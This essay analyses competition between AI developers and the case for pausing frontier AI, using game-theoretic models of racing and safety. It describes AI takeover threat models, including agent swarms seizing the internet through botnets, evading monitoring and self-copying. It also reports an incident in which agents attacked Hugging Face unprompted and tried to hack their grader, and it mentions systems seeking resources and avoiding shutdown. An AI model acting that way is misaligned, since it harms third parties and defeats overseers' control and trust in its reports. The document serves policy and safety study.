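# Race dynamics between AI developers and the case for a pause to reduce takeover risk

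## What are the AI race, a pause and takeover risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China do most of that work, and both governments treat it as a matter of national power. Many of the people involved think the technology could do enormous harm, but many of them also think they cannot slow down while others keep going. This pressure is usually called race dynamics, meaning the way competition to be first changes how much risk each competitor accepts. The most direct remedy is a pause, which is a halt to building AI more capable than today's, either for a set time or until a condition is met.

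The public debate over slowing down dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

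### Who is racing, and for what

Berkowitz counted four leading American laboratories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which is run by Elon Musk and was formerly called xAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American champions, compared with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek, one of that group, was little known before its success in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off US technology shares. The Chinese developers are some months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leaders know that the followers could realistically close a gap of that size.

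The companies compete for revenue, investment and the few researchers who know how to train such systems. The sums are large enough to affect their judgement. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing in September 2026 to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI shares fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. It also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of US output in 2027. Money does not determine every decision, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just postponed his company's share offering on safety grounds. But an executive who slows down is at a disadvantage immediately, while any benefit comes later and is shared by everyone.

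Governments want the same AI systems to deliver economic growth and military strength. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the ablest people. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both, and adds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but a company's roadmap is weak evidence of a government's policy.

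*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) traces the case for racing mainly to the assumption that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. That prospect makes finishing second look intolerable. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a state could finish second and stay secure.

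### What counts as an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes, and people cannot reverse it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that started the events of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would not be a takeover if people could still clear out the infected machines and rebuild. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

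Misuse is a separate danger from takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what is responsible, which in misuse is a person. Anthropic has reported that users in several countries tried to get help from its Claude models with research that could aid in building biological weapons. A model that helps such a user may be working as designed. Mass unemployment is also a separate danger, since it could result from millions of ordinary business decisions in which every system did what its owner wanted. A pause might also affect misuse and unemployment, but for different reasons.

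Takeover needs two things at once: a system powerful enough to defeat the people trying to stop it, and a system whose aims are wrong. Power here covers some quite practical abilities, such as carrying out long plans, evading monitoring, and running copies on machines that the developer does not control. People also have to give the system enough access to use them. The name for wrong aims is misalignment: an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. (An "aim" in this sense is a pattern in what the system does, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

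Misalignment can arise in mundane ways. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores during training, so no one could have detected the problem from the results.

An agent that misses a coin is harmless, but the worry is that a more capable system with slightly wrong aims could have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any aim. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that many future systems will pursue goals, and that those with unaligned goals may prefer a world where they are fully in control.

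An AI system that is powerful or misaligned, but not both, poses a different problem from AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a powerful system with the right aims, which the few people who command it could use to take control of humanity. A misaligned system without enough power to take over causes a smaller incident instead. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

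Both conditions must hold for a takeover, so takeover can be no more likely than the less likely of the two. Making either condition less likely can therefore reduce the risk. Alignment research addresses the aims of AI systems. A pause limits their power directly, because nobody builds a stronger system while it lasts, and affects their aims only by giving researchers more time.

### Halts, conditional pauses and pacing

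People who agree that AI should slow down can mean different things. The simplest proposal is a halt of fixed length, like the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Under a conditional pause, developers might stop when their safety measures fall behind their models' abilities, for example, and resume once the measures catch up. A moratorium is a pause imposed by law or treaty, so it also binds companies that would rather continue.

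Pacing, a milder option, means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief within the industry that if the technology is possible, someone will eventually invent it, so an indefinite stop is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development.

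Any of these can be unilateral or coordinated, and the difference has already affected Anthropic's policy. The company used to have a unilateral commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic released a substantially different policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

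Coordination among American companies would remove that excuse, but they would still face competition from Chinese developers. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He also thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is nine months or less, American companies can't slow down for that long by themselves without falling behind, which is presumably why his plan ends with an attempt at global coordination.

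### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How hard coordination is depends on whether each side would race or hold back if it knew the other was holding back. Game theory has a standard model for each case. In both tables below, two developers, A and B, choose separately whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

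| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice.

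In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but races if it doubts the other will. Swapping the 2s and the 3s turns one game into the other.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Winning alone is now worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it built. A does best to hold back if B does, but should still race if B races. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one results depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same.

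Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. One of their examples shows how a government that fears losing control of a superintelligence can still race to build one. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If the 20 per cent fell to 5, perhaps through inspections, the United States should hold back, even if its fear of losing control stayed the same.

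Martin describes the American companies as caught in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", with neither willing to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Strictly, if assurance is all they lack, they are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and a believable promise to hold back for as long as the other does would be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma that promise would also need enforcement, because a player who is certain of the other's restraint gains most by exploiting it.

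### The argument for a pause

The case for a pause as a protection against takeover is a chain of four claims:

1. Competition leads developers and governments to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.
2. Taking those risks raises the chance of an AI takeover.
3. A pause would break the chain, by holding capabilities still while safety work catches up.
4. A pause needs political support, because competitors will rarely stop by themselves.

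People who accept some of these claims reject others. Amodei has long hoped that competition could become a "race to the top", where companies try to outdo one another on safety, though he grants that commercial incentives can also cause a race to the bottom. If powerful systems turn out to be easy to align, haste might cause many accidents and crimes but add little to the chance of takeover. David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent 12 September promoting the objection that a slowdown lets adversaries who don't share these concerns catch up. In that case, a pause would move the danger elsewhere.

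The politics of a pause are also unsettled. Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, while Berkowitz judged that most people think the industry has too much money at stake to just stop. Counting supporters also doesn't explain why they want a pause. One person may support it because AI seems very powerful and another because AI seems likely to act against human intentions, and neither belief implies the other.

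## Why would developers who fear a disaster still cut back on safety?

The case for a pause starts from the claim that competition makes developers take more risk, and some developers say this is true of them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would back a pause if all his rivals were certain to stop as well. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) say the exchange suggests that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

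Remarks like these are easy to make, so they are weak evidence about what drives the companies. A mathematical model can answer the narrower question of whether the pressure would exist even among developers who reasoned perfectly and sincerely wanted to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work keeps returning to. The paper was first a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

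### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

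A team gets 1 if its own AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Recklessness gives a team a larger advantage when µ is small. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, that point seldom makes up for low capability, but if µ is 0.1, it outweighs any possible difference in capability, so the most reckless team nearly always wins. As µ approaches 0, the only Nash equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

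### Solving for the safety level

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, so if all n of them choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

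1. The team's score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
2. Winning gives the team an expected s, and losing gives it s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε × se/µ.
3. The cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Its AI is then less likely to work by ε, so the cost is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the benefit equals the cost. Setting se/µ = 1/n gives s = µ/(en).

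If µ is at least as large as en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes complete precautions. If µ is smaller, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

The danger comes from the third step. A team that cuts its precautions can cause harm only if it wins, because a losing team's AI never runs. With n teams, each therefore counts only 1/n of the risk it is prepared to create. Adding teams shrinks that fraction without reducing the benefit of cutting precautions, since a larger field is harder to beat but also more tightly bunched at the top.

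Every team ends up worse off as a result. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a team's average payoff as the expected level of safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For given n and e, that payoff is highest when every team takes complete precautions. But when µ is below en, any team can gain by cutting back while the others keep taking complete precautions, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

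### When teams know who is ahead

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. A weak team is unlikely to win the race, so it has little reason to worry about the safety of the AI it would build, and its best hope is to cut corners. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up would then have to abandon every precaution to catch up, and it would gain nothing from a win that is certain to end in disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of a working AI.

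Averaging the risk over every possible winner, or every possible lead, gives the overall chance of disaster.

| What teams know | Condition | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ below en | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Nothing | µ at least en | 0 |
| Own capability | µ below K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) |
| Own capability | µ at least K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| All capabilities | µ below e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |
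| All capabilities | µ at least e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 each choose s = 1.5/2 = 0.75 when they have no information, so the risk is 25 per cent. With private information, K is 2 and the risk is 1 − (2 × 1.5)/(3 × 2), or 50 per cent. With public information, the risk is 1 − 1.5/3 + 0.5³/(3 × 1.5²), or about 52 per cent. The same formulas give the other rows below.

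| Teams and enmity (µ = 1.5) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

These are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ. The comparisons between rows and columns are more useful.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. The increase is largest when teams know nothing, because two teams with knowledge are already fairly reckless. With private information and a high µ, however, adding teams can lower the risk. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

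Halving enmity removes the risk for two teams with no information, and cuts it by a third or more when they have some. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects, which would also reduce the number of teams.

In this model, complete ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge, but secrecy between rivals can be either safer or riskier than openness. At e = 1, two teams that know nothing both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each team knows just its own capability, a team with the highest possible capability, 1.5, still chooses 0.75, but every other team chooses a lower level. Making all capabilities public then raises the risk slightly at e = 1 but lowers it slightly at e = 0.5.

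### Fearing disaster more than defeat

Setting e = 1 assumes that a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. That is a strange assumption if disaster means an AI takeover or human extinction, and it was too strong even for a race against Nazi Germany. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, on the fear that an atomic bomb might set off an explosion of the ocean. Compton wrote that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. In the model's terms, his enmity was below 1. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.)

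To represent a developer with Compton's priorities in the model, suppose that a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, both compared with losing safely, so e is 1/11. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the risk of disaster is then 0 per cent with no information, 18 per cent with private information and 6 per cent with public information. Fear of disaster makes the race much safer but doesn't remove the risk, because weak teams still undercut one another when they can't see who is ahead.

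Polborn reaches a harsher result with a different model, in which every player ends up with a working system unless there is a catastrophe. Each player decides how much to restrain its system. Looser restrictions make a system more powerful, but the least restrained system determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A parameter α measures how much a power advantage raises a player's chance of winning. A player whose system is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time at α = 3 and 95 per cent at α = 30.

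For two players with the same ten-to-one fear of catastrophe, Polborn's formula puts the risk in the safest equilibrium at 7 per cent when α = 3 and 42 per cent when α = 30. Everyone being totally reckless is also an equilibrium, because a player who shows restraint alone becomes less likely to win without making anyone safer. So if small advantages decide who wins, developers can fear disaster far more than defeat and still run a large risk of disaster.

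Both models also assume that the players know how much risk they are taking. Compton set a limit of about three in a million on the chance of destroying the earth, and the project went ahead when the calculations came out slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had picked the right theory. AI developers have much less theory to rely on than the physicists did.

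### Does a larger field make the race worse?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the winner alone determines whether there is a disaster. Without that assumption, extra competitors can lower the risk. In Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two players, and increasing the number to five lowers it from 7 to 4 per cent at α = 3, and from 42 to 32 per cent at α = 30. A small edge is less likely to beat four rivals than one, so a player gains less from being slightly more reckless. The main drawback stays the same, because the most reckless player endangers itself whether or not it wins.

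Which model fits better therefore depends on whether a runner-up's system can also cause the disaster. Several companies already deploy frontier systems at the same time, which looks more like Polborn's case. The Armstrong model fits better if the first sufficiently powerful system can stop all the others.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the structure of the Armstrong model but lets the loser's precautions count towards overall safety. Each side then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, the risk in the first cell of the worked example rises from 25 to about 63 per cent.

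The main change Emery-Xu and colleagues make to the Armstrong model is to add luck. In the Armstrong model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, but research is rarely so predictable. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on a parameter m, which they call decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time at m = 1 and about 65 per cent at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues. As m falls towards 0, cutting corners improves a team's chances so little that both teams take complete precautions.

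Luck also changes the effect of information. For two fairly hostile states, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. The finding that public knowledge adds danger between hostile states therefore depends on small leads being decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see rising decisiveness in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, the Americans could roughly forecast when they would have a bomb, and they put speed ahead of caution. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have sped up the project anyway.

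In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

In the model, companies also race once there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether it took part or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is probably the most direct explanation of why an executive might warn about AI and build it anyway. The same reasoning gives such an executive a selfish reason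 to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every company reduces the pressure on each to race.

Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. With few companies, more resources can make the technology safer, because each company can invest more in both speed and safety. Beyond the critical number of companies, more resources add to the danger. Restricting computing power could therefore improve safety in an industry with many companies but reduce it in one with few.

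According to the same account, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. That contradicts the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unilateral commitment to pause. The model suggests that a believable promise is useful even before anyone else makes one, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment was working, since rivals respond only to a promise they believe.

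### When safety costs nothing, and when developers can stop

In all of these models, safety slows a developer down. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition to release new AI systems has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. The argument holds for some precautions. Customers won't pay for an AI that ignores their instructions, so a company that fixes the problem gains ground. Precautions like this don't lower a developer's score, so it would take them in any race.

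Other precautions are harder to sell. A company that delays a release by three months to look for rare but dangerous behaviour has nothing to show its customers if it finds none. The models apply to precautions like this one. So evidence that chatbots have become better behaved under competition is of little use for judging whether companies test enough for the failures that could lead to a takeover.

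*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can push companies to deploy AI too early, but that competing companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting to learn from a rival helps only if the rival's mistakes are survivable.

The Armstrong model also leaves out the option of not building, which a pause depends on. Its teams can choose how careful to be, but one of them always finishes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simpler model in which each side either builds or pauses. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If the loser's misaligned AI could also cause the disaster, pausing can become the only stable outcome when the risk is very high. The same possibility makes the race more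 dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because neither side can stay out of the race.

Finally, each team in the Armstrong model chooses its safety level only once, whereas real developers choose again with every system they train. A company that cut back on safety while disaster seemed remote could become more careful as the danger grew, or could slow down for a month and see whether its rivals did the same. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, a model with a single choice can't represent developers observing one another and coordinating over time.

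## When does self-interest favour holding back instead of racing?

A developer that can watch its rivals and change speed at any time can hold back for as long as the others do, an option that the one-shot models leave out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government making them. They published the paper on 24 September, twelve days after the heads of the leading American companies endorsed slower development.

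### A race against a safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its progress so far, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, safety work needs two years to catch up with one year of full-speed development.

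There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. This rate stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the model includes no other harm. A firm that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to slow down.

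A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, two tied firms that advance together both see their profits grow, at a rate of α − β a year if they race.

### What two tied firms would choose together

Suppose the firms are tied at the safety threshold and must either all pace or all race forever. They discount future profits at rate r, and above the threshold the hazard is a constant λ.

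1. If both pace, they advance at speed g. Their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without any risk, and are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times the current annual profit.
2. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits exactly as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).
3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β).
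4. The discount rate cancels, leaving λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same comparison works with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does.

If α − β = 0.2 a year and g = 0.5, profits grow at 20 per cent a year in a race and 10 per cent under pacing, so the cutoff hazard is 10 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years at a hazard of 5 per cent, 5 years at 10 per cent and 3.3 years at 20 per cent.

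At a hazard of 9 per cent a year, both firms would still prefer to race, even though the race would end in disaster after about eleven years on average. They tolerate such a high risk because they discount the distant future heavily and stand to lose only profits.

The cutoff depends heavily on its inputs. If safety work sped up to g = 0.8, the cutoff would fall to 4 per cent, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. If a year of joint racing doubled both firms' profits, α − β would be about 0.69, and the cutoff at g = 0.5 would be 35 per cent. Rapid commercial growth therefore makes restraint much harder to justify to shareholders, even at a hazard most other people would find unacceptable.

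### What each firm would do on its own

A preference for pacing together doesn't guarantee that either firm will pace. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the safety threshold, and they find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the same expression as in the joint comparison, but it comes from a different argument. If one firm abandons pacing and races, its rival can at best keep up, so the racing firm earns at least what it would if both raced. Below the cutoff, that is more than it would earn by pacing, so pacing from a tie at the threshold can't last.

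The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, comes from the case where the leader's rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold for a while, it gives up (1 − g)α a year in growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival advances equally fast either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. When the hazard exceeds this cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down, so constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

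In the example with α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, the upper cutoff also depends on how much the firms hurt each other:

| Effective hazard per year | Mild rivalry (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | Fierce rivalry (α = 0.5, β = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Only racing | Only racing |
| 10% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 15% to 25% | Only pacing | Racing or pacing |
| Above 25% | Only pacing | Only pacing |

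Where both racing and pacing are possible, the firms face a trust dilemma. Both firms would rather pace, but if they are tied and only one slows down, it loses ground while its rival keeps the frontier in the dangerous zone. In this example, fiercer rivalry doesn't change the point at which pacing becomes possible, but it widens the range of hazards over which the firms can get stuck in a race.

Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind always races, and the leader at some point slows or stops to let it catch up. The two advance together only after that.

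The firms may also start pacing too late, when they are already too far above the threshold. They would then have to pause for safety work while the systems they had already built continued to pose a risk. With a constant hazard of 12 per cent and a discount rate of 30 per cent, the formulas imply that tied firms would accept a pause of about five months. At 20 per cent they would accept about nineteen months. If safety work needed longer than that, they would race, even at a hazard where they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

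### Two states and a 15 per cent risk

Governments care about more than profit, and Roussel and colleagues model two of them. Each state chooses either to race to superintelligence, accepting a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and take full precautions. Four quantities determine what it does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, measures how much better it is to finish first than second. At W = 0 a safe defeat is as good as a safe win, and at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
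- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever causes the catastrophe.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker state wins.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck affects which state wins the race. It is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas some state always wins. So when a higher σ makes a pause more attractive, it does so because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage, not because superintelligence may be impossible.

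Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so a pause is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, but its win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so breaking the pause no longer benefits it once C reaches 1.6. If the rival is already racing, self-interest favours pausing only if C is at least 8.9.

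These thresholds produce four situations. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each will pause if the other does. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. The same formulas show how a lead changes the picture:

| Situation | States level | Front-runner ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
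| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

With that lead, the front-runner wins 88 per cent of the time if both states pause, so it has little to gain from taking risks. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless it fears catastrophe quite strongly. A clear lead therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach. The pause is stable only once C reaches 3.6, compared with 1.6 for evenly matched states. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader is the more cautious state and risks being overtaken. Above 3.6, neither state has to trust the other for the pause to hold, whereas evenly matched states would need that trust until C reached 8.9.

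Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence would reduce that advantage, so it would help for the same reason that lower enmity does in the 2013 model. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

These numbers greatly overstate the case for pausing alone. The formulas use the same 15 per cent for the risk a racing state accepts and for the head start it gains over a paused one, so a paused state falls only slightly behind. In a real halt, it could fall much further behind. If a paused state were certain to lose to a racing one, a mutual pause would still hold once C reached 2.3, but pausing alone would never be in a state's interest, because its rival would create the same risk anyway. The conclusion that holds in both cases is that a state should pause if it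 fears catastrophe enough and its rival will pause too.

The model also treats a moratorium oddly, because mutual pausing still ends with one state winning safely, whereas nobody wins under a lasting moratorium. If each state valued that stalemate no more highly than total defeat, C would have to reach 5.7 before breaking the pause stopped being in a state's interest. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that a mutual pause leaves both sides where they are. Neither side can lose while both keep to the pause, so how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether a mutual pause is stable and matters only when a state doubts that its rival will pause.

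Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but choosing the inputs involves judgement. Roussel and colleagues say that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and they use 15 per cent to include outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. To argue that states increasingly fear such outcomes, they cite open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of government safety institutes. These are decent evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government's C has passed 1.6.

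### Why the race might be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion without estimating the chance of losing control. They accept two assumptions that people use to justify racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make winning the race extremely dangerous.

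First, a rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a reason to attack before the project is finished, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. It might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Second, a system that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. Winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped very quickly, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so a democracy that raced to protect itself might win and still cease to be a democracy.

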